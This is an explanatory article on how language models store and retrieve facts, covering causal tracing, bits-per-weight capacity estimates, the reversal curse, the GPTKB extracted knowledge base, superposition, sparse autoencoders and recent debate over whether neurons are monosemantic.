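Most of the experiments on single facts used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so their results may not hold for other models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In the GPT and Llama families, early MLP layers at the last subject token again had large effects. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers had larger effects than the MLP layers, and much of the effect came from a single layer.

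Their tests give conflicting evidence about what this means. If early attention matters so much in Qwen, then holding it at its corrupted values should undo the benefit of restoring an earlier vector, but this made hardly any difference. Choe and colleagues conclude that this test does not suppress attention thoroughly enough. When they instead set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, the results again pointed to attention. They may be right, but they preferred the test that agreed with their first result, and each model's results are based on 100 sentences. The four models they discuss in most detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion weights. The account centered on MLP layers has held up for Llama, but the question is still open for Qwen.

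### What "located" means

These experiments make a good case that models know where landmarks are, if knowing means having an internal state that causes the answer. An experimenter can find activations at the subject's last token that restore the correct city as the answer, and can also make the model name a different city. But they need both the prompt and the answer to start causal tracing, because the method measures the probability of that answer, such as "Paris". Someone who did not know where the Eiffel Tower is could learn it from the model's reply, without a trace.

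The attention heads come closest to containing an entry one could look up, because the product of $W_V$ and $W_O$ requires no prompt. But Geva and colleagues already knew the right answer when they checked whether it was among a head's top ten. Since GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, a reader who didn't know the answer would face up to 12,000 candidates for each token in the tower's name, with nothing to indicate which were cities or which heads the model would use. The linear formula of Hernandez and colleagues does return an answer that its user did not supply, but its input is the vector that the running model computes at "Tower", and building the formula requires eight other landmarks whose cities the model already gets right.

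## Invented biographies and an extracted knowledge base: how much is stored and how much comes out

Tracing one fact through a model does not show how many facts the model stores, or how many it can give when asked. Both are hard to measure in a commercial model because outsiders do not know its training text. If the model correctly says where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have learned this from a biography or from the same question with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing people and training models from scratch only on their biographies.

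### Counting facts in bits

For each of 100,000 people, a program randomly picked a name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, so none of these gives a clue to the others. It then added the city of the employer's headquarters and wrote a six-sentence biography, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and later mentions a job at Meta Platforms.

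Because the attributes are random, the researchers can calculate exactly how much there is to learn. Picking one major out of 100 takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) calculate how many of those bits a model has learned from the probability it gives to the right answer. If it gives Anya's major a probability of 1/4, it is still missing two bits, so it has learned about 4.6. They count only the names and attributes, since a model can predict the words in between without knowing anything about Anya.

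There are 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers in the count, so one person's record takes

$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

The headquarters adds nothing because it follows from the employer. The model must also learn which of 160 million possible names are in use, which for $N$ people costs about $\log_2(160{,}000{,}000/N)$ bits per name. A model with $P$ weights that has learned everything about $N$ people therefore stores

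$$R = \frac{N\left(\log_2 \frac{160{,}000{,}000}{N} + 47.6\right)}{P} \text{ bits per weight}$$

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models built like GPT-2, with between 1 million and 500 million weights, on invented biographies of up to 10 million people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, in varied wording. The best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per weight, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3.

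At 2 bits per weight, a model with GPT-2 Small's 124.4 million weights can hold about 249 million bits, or 31 megabytes. If the training text describes 4.7 million people, each name takes $\log_2(160/4.7) = 5.1$ bits and each person takes 52.7 bits including the name, for a total of 248 million bits. A model this full would still make some mistakes. Models answered almost perfectly only when the load was at most 1.8 bits per weight, which by the same formula is about 4.2 million people for a model of this size.

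At 16 bits per weight, the file for this model takes up 249 megabytes, eight times as much as the facts in it. When the researchers rounded every weight to 8 bits after training, the models lost almost no capacity, so the facts fill a quarter of the 8-bit file. Rounding to 4 bits cut the models' capacity to 0.7 bits per weight.

Models with no MLP layers also stored about as much per weight as the others. But when each fact came up only 100 times in training, removing the MLP layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. This suggests that models learn facts faster with MLP layers, and that transformers don't have to rely on those layers for recall as heavily as GPT-2 XL does.

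A model stores two bits per weight under ideal conditions. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight. Mixing in text about people who came up too rarely to be worth learning reduced it much further. With seven parts of this junk to one part of useful text, and 100 exposures, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model learned which source was worth remembering without anyone labeling that source as good.

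Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They extrapolate to this size from experiments whose largest model was one-fourteenth as large. The comparison with Wikipedia and textbooks also depends on their guess that 20.5 billion words of such text contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than one bit per word.

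### Facts that no question reaches

In the earlier experiments on extraction, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small on one biography per person, going over the text 540 times. Given the text up to an attribute, the model predicted the attribute's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", to teach it what a question is. They tested it with questions about the other half, whose biographies it had memorized equally well.

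It answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. The birth date, which always came directly after the name, did best at 33%. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, did no better. What did help was describing the same people in more than one way:

| Biographies in the training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
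| One per person, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the model's last layer at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the probe identified the employer only 2% of the time until the words just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned that whoever was born on this date, in this city, and studied this subject at this university works for Meta, rather than that Anya works for Meta. After training on five shuffled wordings per person, the probe could read all six attributes almost perfectly right after the name. When the order keeps changing, only the name reliably comes before every attribute, so it is the best place to attach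 them. GPT-2 XL also gathers information about a landmark in a vector at the end of the landmark's name.

The one-biography model still stores the facts. Given the words "Anya Briar Forger was born on", it should produce her employer if it continues to the end of the biography, since it has memorized the whole text. A question about her employer fails because it leads the model to a state in which the employer is not available. In Budding's terms, no common factor mediates all the prompts about Anya's job, so the model lacks tacit knowledge of it even though it can recite the sentence that states it.

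The figure of 2 bits per weight includes knowledge that a user may never get out by asking. When Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their count with models trained on a single, fixed biography per person, capacity was only slightly lower, although questions can extract almost none of what such a model has memorized.

Real models probably do better than the one that scored 9.7%, because the internet describes many people and places in many ways, and this seems to help models recall facts about the others too. When the researchers added another 100,000 people with five shuffled biographies each, accuracy for the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. The model seems to have learned to link facts to names. But the extra biographies had to be similar in form, and adding a large amount of text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.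 Mixing questions into the training text from the beginning also worked, and the model got 86.6% right for people whose questions it had never seen.

### Two bits or 3.6 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) arrived at a higher figure, 3.6 bits per weight, by measuring how much a model helps to compress its training data. Anyone who has the model can encode a text in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that text. If training on a text makes its encoding shorter, the model must contain information about the text.

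But a good model also shortens the code for texts it has never seen. It might predict the digits of $2^{100}$ because it can multiply. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data, and count only the additional saving:

$$\text{memorized bits} = \log_2 \max(p_{\text{model}},\, p_{\text{reference}}) - \log_2 p_{\text{reference}}$$

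If the reference model predicts the digits equally well, the result is zero.

To measure capacity, the researchers trained small models on random strings, which contain nothing to generalize from. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried 11 bits and a string 704. They increased the number of strings until the total amount memorized stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million weights, for instance, leveled off at 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 per weight, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average over all models only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

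*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per weight as a refinement of Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2, and combines the two into a range of 2 to 4. Morris and colleagues also present their figure as a slightly larger estimate of the same quantity. They attribute the lower estimate to quantization (rounding the weights), but Allen-Zhu and Li derived it from the models' predictions and used rounding only as a further test.

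The two numbers measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, while the model also has to learn the English around them and connect each name to several values that can come up in any order. In a random string every token counts, and the model only has to continue the string from its beginning. Morris and colleagues also trained for longer, running a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, so each string in a set of 36,000 would have come up about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for Anya's birthday. Going from 100 to 1,000 exposures doubled the capacity for biographies, so longer training may explain some of the difference. It would be a mistake to multiply a model's size by 3.6 and treat the result as an amount of knowledge, because a random string has no subject that anyone could ask about.

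Morris and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, memorization rises with the amount of training data until the model is full. It then falls, because the model does better by learning patterns that many texts share. In some cases, they could tell training passages from new ones almost perfectly (a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing) just from how well the model predicted them, yet the model could not reproduce any of the training passages from their opening words. With enough training data and no duplicates, models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so those completions were good predictions and not stored copies. This finding does not cover texts that appear many times in the training data, such as famous books.

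### Questions that turn a fact around

A model that can state a fact may still be unable to use it reliably. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) took a model that gave nearly everyone's birth date correctly and trained it to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. After 10,000 examples, it was right 76% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. When it wrote the month first, it was right 94% of the time. A similar model that could state the full date often failed when asked only for the year, because the month and day always came before the year in the training text.

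GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2023. It could give celebrities' birth dates almost without error, but when the researchers asked which of two people born between 1900 and 1910 was older, it was right 52% of the time. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which should avoid this problem.

The model's failure to recall a name from a person's attributes was harder to fix. Every biography started with the person's name, and the researchers asked for the first name of whoever had a given birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace. Accuracy was close to zero, even though the model could supply every one of those attributes when given the name, and even when its training included such questions about other people. Accuracy improved only when the training text put some of the attributes before the name.

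Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*, which found that learning "A is B" does not teach a model "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund and colleagues trained existing models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When a prompt gave the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

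Ordinary training explains this fairly well. A model trained on text that gives Daphne Barrington's name before her film learns to predict the film from the name, but never has to predict the name from the film. Editing a fact with ROME has the same one-way effect. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could produce the next one 65.9% of the time, but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time. It did better at recalling the preceding verse in the Bible because it could write down a verse's number, subtract one and recall the verse with that number.

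Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that generative models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period" looks too strong in light of later work, at least as a claim about all language models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. The researchers then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points by changing how they fine-tuned it. But seeing text on both sides of a gap is not enough by itself. Allen-Zhu and Li had tried a BERT-type model, which also learns to fill gaps, and for most attributes it failed even on forward questions, because it tended to predict a word from its neighbors instead of from the person's name.

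In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained the usual kind of model on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names left intact. It did far better on reversal tasks than a standard model given the same total computation. They argue that more data alone will not solve the problem, because a few facts come up constantly while most come up rarely, and a rarely mentioned fact may appear in only one direction.

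Anyone with a list of names can get around the reversal curse, though slowly, by asking the model for each person's birth date, writing the answers in a table, and searching the table for October 2, 1996. The table can be searched by name or by date, regardless of how the model stored the facts.

### Writing the knowledge out

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, tried to do this for everything a model knows, without starting from a list of names. Earlier studies had mostly taken facts from existing databases and checked whether a model could complete them. That gives a percentage, but it cannot uncover anything the researchers did not think to ask about. Hu and colleagues let each answer supply the next questions. Their model was GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model that OpenAI released in 2024, and they called the result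 GPTKB (KB stands for "knowledge base"). It works like this:

1. Give the model a subject and ask for facts about it as triples of subject, relation and object. The first subject was Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined linked documents in 1945, and one of the triples connects him to MIT. The prompt indicates roughly how many triples to return, with more for better-known subjects.
2. Ask the same model which of the objects are named entities, such as particular people, places or works. Without this filter, the process drifted off into translations and other facts about language.
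3. Use every new entity as a subject and repeat. MIT is one step away from Bush, Alan Turing two and Kyoto three.
4. Stop after ten levels.
5. Clean up the result. An algorithm merges relations with similar names, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", which reduced 788,000 relations to 567,000. It also merges classes and some duplicate people, and the model arranges the classes in a hierarchy.

Hu and colleagues asked a language model about 5.8 million entities and got 101 million triples (subject, relation, object) about 2.9 million of them. The run took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trials. The resulting knowledge base, GPTKB, is much smaller than Wikidata, which volunteers have been building for years and which has 1.62 billion statements. But GPTKB is larger than several other well-known databases and includes matters they leave out, such as people's hobbies.

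Checking so many triples is harder than producing them, so the researchers sampled 1,000. They ran a web search for each one and had another model, Llama 3.1 70B, compare the triple with the results. Llama rated 31% of the triples as confirmed, 61% as plausible but unconfirmed, 1% as implausible and 7% as false. The share of true triples could therefore be between about a third and nine tenths, depending on how many of the plausible ones are true. Of the subjects, 74% could be found on the web. Some of the others, such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72", appeared because the model that produced the triples continued a pattern.

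The share of triples confirmed on the web depended heavily on the model. In runs of about 20,000 entities each, it was 38% for GPT-4o-mini, 69% for Llama 3.1 70B and 78% for GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. A full run with GPT-4o would have cost an estimated $825,000.

GPTKB also contains contradictions. It lists the river Elbe under five names and gives its length as 1,094 kilometers three times and 1,091 kilometers twice. Of 318,000 triples that name someone's spouse, only 8,000 have a counterpart in the other direction. Hu and colleagues link this to the reversal curse, which may well be the main reason. But a counterpart can also be missing because the process stopped before it reached the spouse, or because the model left the marriage out of a short list of facts about that person.

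Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a second edition of the knowledge base in *GPTKB v1.5*. They spent $14,000 on a run with the larger GPT-4.1 and again got about 100 million triples, this time about 6.1 million entities. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, put the new edition's overall accuracy at 75%, well below what GPT models score on popular tests of knowledge. In a sample of 1,000 entities, about 84% belonged to the arts and humanities and 0.2% to science. The model also supplied the file names of tens of thousands of logos, album covers and signatures, probably because it had memorized them from Wikipedia or Wikidata.

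### Is the list the model's knowledge?

Ghosh and colleagues treat GPTKB v1.5 as an "epistemic twin", a comprehensive symbolic approximation of what the model knows, but there are good reasons to doubt that it is one.

Hu and colleagues repeated the question about Vannevar Bush 100 times. The model returned about 21 triples in 52 runs, about 38 in 32 runs, and nothing readable in ten. The 52 shorter answers contained 79 different triples in total, although some were paraphrases. A single answer therefore leaves out much of what the model would return about Bush in other runs, and GPTKB contains only one answer for each subject. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) notes that the original GPTKB came from one run, in English, from one starting point.

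In the finished GPTKB, 860,000 entities have exactly 10 triples and 66,000 have exactly 50, with most of the others close to one of these numbers. The model is unlikely to know exactly ten things about each of 860,000 subjects, so the prompt's hints about length probably determined when it stopped listing them.

The contents of an extracted knowledge base also depend on which facts the model states. Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew more men or more women. It said men, which they mark as false because GPTKB v1.5 has 1.16 women for every man. But that ratio covers only people whose gender the model stated, about 22% of the total. In the first edition, the gender entries were 15,000 female and 8,000 male, while a count by first name gave 47% male and 37% female, so the model had apparently stated gender more often for women. Unless GPT-4.1, the model behind v1.5, behaves very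 differently, the ratio of 1.16 reflects how often it states gender for women and men rather than how many of each it has stored, and ChatGPT's answer may have been right.

The stopping rule cuts off anything more than ten steps from Bush. The format also limits what can be extracted, since a triple can hold a birthplace but hardly how to prove a theorem or what makes a joke funny, and the process queries the model only about named entities. For these reasons, Hu and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the model's factual knowledge. However, the full count of 101 million triples is too high for a lower bound because it includes false ones, which are not knowledge. Some of the true ones may not be stored either. A model that sees an unfamiliar Japanese name can guess that the person is Japanese and be right most of the time. Morris and colleagues would count such a correct guess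 as generalization.

Still, one can compare the size of GPTKB with the capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, 2 bits per weight. An invented person has 47.6 bits of attributes in six triples, or about 8 bits per triple, so each triple takes up about 4 weights. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4o-mini, but press estimates put it at around 8 billion weights, or 79 for every triple in GPTKB. The model therefore produced about a twentieth of what the biography experiments would allow. Several things could explain the gap, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. The model also needs weights for grammar, programming and everything else it can do. It saw most facts far fewer than 1,000 times, mixed with a lot of junk text, and a question that starts with the subject's name may not retrieve some of what it stored.

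The newest edition, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), merges duplicates and distinguishes entities with the same name during extraction rather than afterwards. It has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, well under half the triples of the earlier editions, but it has 66,000 classes, compared with 4,715 in the first. Because the counts vary so much between editions, it is risky to treat the size of an extracted knowledge base as a measure of how much a model knows.

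The same caution applies to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which estimates the number of weights in a closed model from the facts it can supply. Two models with the same number of weights can differ greatly in how many facts they give when questioned, depending on how often their training text repeated each fact and in how many wordings.

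## A neuron that responds to cats and cars

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google introduced in 2014, has a neuron labeled 4e:55. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They could easily describe many of the network's other neurons, such as curve detectors, but this one seemed to do several unrelated things. They called such neurons polysemantic.

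Polysemantic neurons make it hard to understand a network one neuron at a time. If 4e:55 is active, the picture may show a cat or a car, and it is unclear which matters to the later neurons that receive its output. The problem looked even worse in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) rated the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

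Most researchers came to see superposition as the cause of the neuron's mixed responses, and they built tools to undo it. Cammarata had helped to spread this explanation, but he withdrew it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He now thinks that 4e:55 and most neurons in modern language models each have one main job.

### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. For example, a network with two dimensions can represent five features as arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart in the order cat, car, tree, boat, lamp. The cat's arrow is $(1, 0)$ and the car's is $(0.31, 0.95)$.

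The network represents a picture by adding up the arrows for the features in it. It checks for a feature by taking the dot product $v \cdot r$ of that feature's arrow $v$ and the total $r$. If the arrows were all at right angles, a picture of just a cat would give 0 on every check except the one for cats. Here, the dot product is $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ for neighboring arrows and $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$ for the others.

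| In the picture | Cat | Car | Tree | Boat | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Cat and car | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Cat and tree | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes the overlap when the picture shows only a cat. The cat's check gives 0.69 and all the others give 0. The network also correctly detects a cat and a car together. But when a cat appears with a tree, only the car's check is above zero, so the network misses the cat and the tree and detects a car that isn't there. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same kind of mix-up, in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple".

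Such mix-ups are rare when the features themselves are rare. Suppose each of the five features appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the others. Two or more then appear together in only about one picture in 1,000. If each appeared in half of all pictures, two or more would appear together in 81% of pictures, and the scheme would be useless. *Toy Models of Superposition* found that small networks learned the five-arrow arrangement when features were rare, but represented only two features, at right angles, when features were common.

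Superposition is easier in larger spaces. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and two random directions in it typically overlap by only about 0.04, so the model has room for many more than 768 directions that barely interfere with one another.

If the two dimensions of the plane are neurons, the first one has the value 1 for a cat, 0.31 for a car or a lamp, and −0.81 for a tree or a boat. This neuron is polysemantic, so looking at it alone won't reveal a single meaning. But a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains. For example, two features with the arrows $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ don't overlap, but each affects both neurons.

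### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, the obvious remedy is to find the arrows. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train for this purpose. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the language model and tries to rebuild it from a long list of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, called the dictionary:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_j f_j d_j$$

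The number $f_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is active. Training adjusts the directions $d_j$, the detectors $e_j$ and the biases to make the following quantity small over many millions of activation vectors:

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term is the error in the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The directions are fixed at length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making them longer.

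In the five-arrow example, a dictionary with only the two axes can rebuild the car's vector exactly, with a penalty of $0.31 + 0.95 = 1.26$ (times $\lambda$). A dictionary that includes the car's own arrow can do so with a penalty of 1. Over many pictures, the penalty therefore pushes the dictionary toward the five arrows. The penalty can also lead to a wrong answer when a picture shows a cat and a tree. The sum of their arrows is exactly 0.62 times the car's arrow, so the sparse autoencoder will rebuild the picture from "car", with a penalty of 0.62, instead of from "cat" and "tree", with a penalty of 2.

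Training doesn't label the directions it produces. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most, and a person or a language model describes what these passages have in common. To score the label, researchers give it to another model, which predicts where the direction will be active in new passages. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the better the score.

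Bricken and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to the 512 neurons of their one-layer model and studied 4,096 features. Some features responded to Arabic script or to DNA sequences. The median feature scored 12 on the scale where the median neuron had scored 0.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models, and published the results in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, taken from the residual stream in the middle of the model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest normal value, the model claimed to be the bridge. They also found features connected with deception, but warned against reading too much into them because a model can represent the idea of a lie without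 lying. A later post in the thread cited this work as part of very significant progress on superposition.

### What the dictionaries leave out

The makers of the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet pointed out that it was incomplete. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but they found features for only about 60% of them. Dictionaries also copy a model's activations inexactly, and the copies leave out information the model uses. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with copies from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model did only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

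Labels often fit a feature only when it is strongly active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also responded weakly to other tourist attractions. A feature can also fail to activate on inputs that its label covers. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues found features that seem to mean "starts with S" but don't activate on certain words that do, such as "short", because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. Someone who relied on the label would wrongly conclude that "short" doesn't start with S. Training encourages this pattern because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of two.

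It's also unclear how much a dictionary reflects the model and how much it reflects the sparse autoencoder. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several sparse autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, with different random starting numbers, and found that only about 30% of the features matched. Other researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Common overall measures of quality did not reliably distinguish these autoencoders from ones trained on real models. Even a random network can preserve some of the structure in the text it processes.

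Sparse autoencoders gave disappointing results on practical tasks. On AxBench, a 2025 test of whether a method can detect a concept in a model or steer the model toward it, they did worse than simple baselines, and an ordinary prompt steered the model better. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on Stanford's website, cites this result along with the complaint that training sparse autoencoders is more an art than a science. In March 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, reporting that a simple linear probe was better at recognizing harmful requests.

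Defenders had two good replies, though neither deals with the missing remainder. Dana Arad and colleagues noted that some features react to a concept in the input while others affect the output. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times better, which brought sparse autoencoders level with methods that require labeled examples. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that the tests had measured the wrong thing. If we already know which concept to look for, we can collect examples and fit a probe, but a dictionary can find concepts that nobody thought of.

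### Making the weights readable

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to explain a model's activations, but they still have to work out which weights produce those activations. Two other lines of research aim to extract readable parts directly from the weights.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025 by changing how they trained the model. They forced most weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This discourages superposition, because spreading a feature over many neurons takes many connections. They trained the models on Python code. Then, for each of 20 simple tasks, they deleted every part of the model that the task did not require.

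In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks of either kind, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its kind to the end of the text. A person can follow the whole mechanism. The model still does the task when only these few connections are kept, and fails when they are deleted.

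When Gao and colleagues compared their models with ordinary ones that predicted text equally well, the parts needed for a task were about 16 times smaller in their models. But their models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers could not keep them readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. The method can produce a small model that people can understand, but it does not explain the models already in use, apart from some early attempts to connect the two.

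Parameter decomposition starts with a finished model and splits its weights into a sum. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed this in January 2025. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each input should need only a few of them, and each piece should be as simple as possible. In a later version, the pieces of a weight matrix have the same rank-one form as a ROME edit:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

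To find out which pieces an input needs, the method shrinks the others by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same.

The weights of the five-arrow network form a matrix with two rows and five columns, one column for each arrow. The right decomposition splits this matrix into five pieces, each with one of the columns and zeros elsewhere. Each piece stands for a single feature, although neither neuron does. Braun and colleagues recovered such pieces from a toy network of this kind.

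Their first tests all used toy networks. Late in 2025, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs adapted the method to transformers and found pieces of GPT-2 Small connected with golf and with basketball. This is encouraging after the failed attempt to read athletes' sports from MLP weights, but a handful of pieces is far from an explanation of the model's 124 million weights.

### A neuron for pointed shapes

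Cammarata's essay makes the more radical proposal of going back to the neurons. He had seen the example pictures for 4e:55 hundreds of times before he asked what one thing they might have in common. It then seemed obvious that they shared a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. An article in the Hindustan Times adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that round shapes inhibit it.

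These examples contradict an earlier claim in *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the website LessWrong. If such a neuron stood for sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to the explainer, researchers had done such experiments and found that only cats and cars activated the neuron, but they may not have tested pool tables.

Cammarata found more than 100 neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He explains neurons with several meanings more generally by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern during training and then comes to detect related ones too. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't watched this neuron develop would see no connection between "iy" and "do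 it yourself".

Under superposition, the things that share a neuron should be unrelated, because a network has many equally good ways to pack features so that they don't interfere. Recursive generalization predicts that they should be related, at least in how the network processes them.

To test this, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture but the same size and training data. He judges 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer to be easy to interpret, whereas almost none were interpretable in the original. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general, while the larger networks had separate neurons for many specific kinds of car. If superposition were caused by a shortage of neurons, the smallest networks should have had the strangest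 mixtures instead.

He also reconsiders a second example from *Zoom In*, a set of connections that seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. He and Olah had assumed that later neurons reassemble the car feature from those dog neurons. He now reports that none do, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another example with the right structure.

The experiments on size are the best evidence in the essay, because they could have supported superposition and did not. They still rest largely on one group's judgment of which neurons are easy to interpret. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* gives evidence for superposition in the same network, describing a sparse autoencoder that found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered. Cammarata could reply that an in-between curve is two neighboring curve neurons active together, which is ordinary composition.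 If so, a complete list of the neurons would still not be a complete list of what the network detects.

His own claim about 4e:55 is now more modest. According to Head Topics, the claim as revised on 30 October is that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the underlying feature they share.

### From 1.7% to 90%

The figures that attracted the most attention concern language models.

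| Model and date | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons for which a short description by GPT-4 predicted at least half the variation in activation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job, in a preliminary audit | about 90% |

The first figure comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI and represents 5,203 of 307,200 neurons. Each row uses a different measure. In 2023, a short text had to predict a neuron's activations, while in 2026 the activations only had to belong together, which is much easier to satisfy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, admires the essay but points out that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable. The second row at least keeps the model the same. With 500 neurons, chance would move that result by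 only about four percentage points either way, so the definition of "one main meaning" matters far more than the sample size.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many newer models, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, and the product can be clearly positive or clearly negative. The neuron adds its outgoing weights to the residual stream when the product is positive and subtracts them when it is negative. Cammarata counts the two cases separately. A pole is clean if it has one main function, so a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative has two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean, and a neuron's two poles are clean independently of each other, then both are clean in 81% of neurons.

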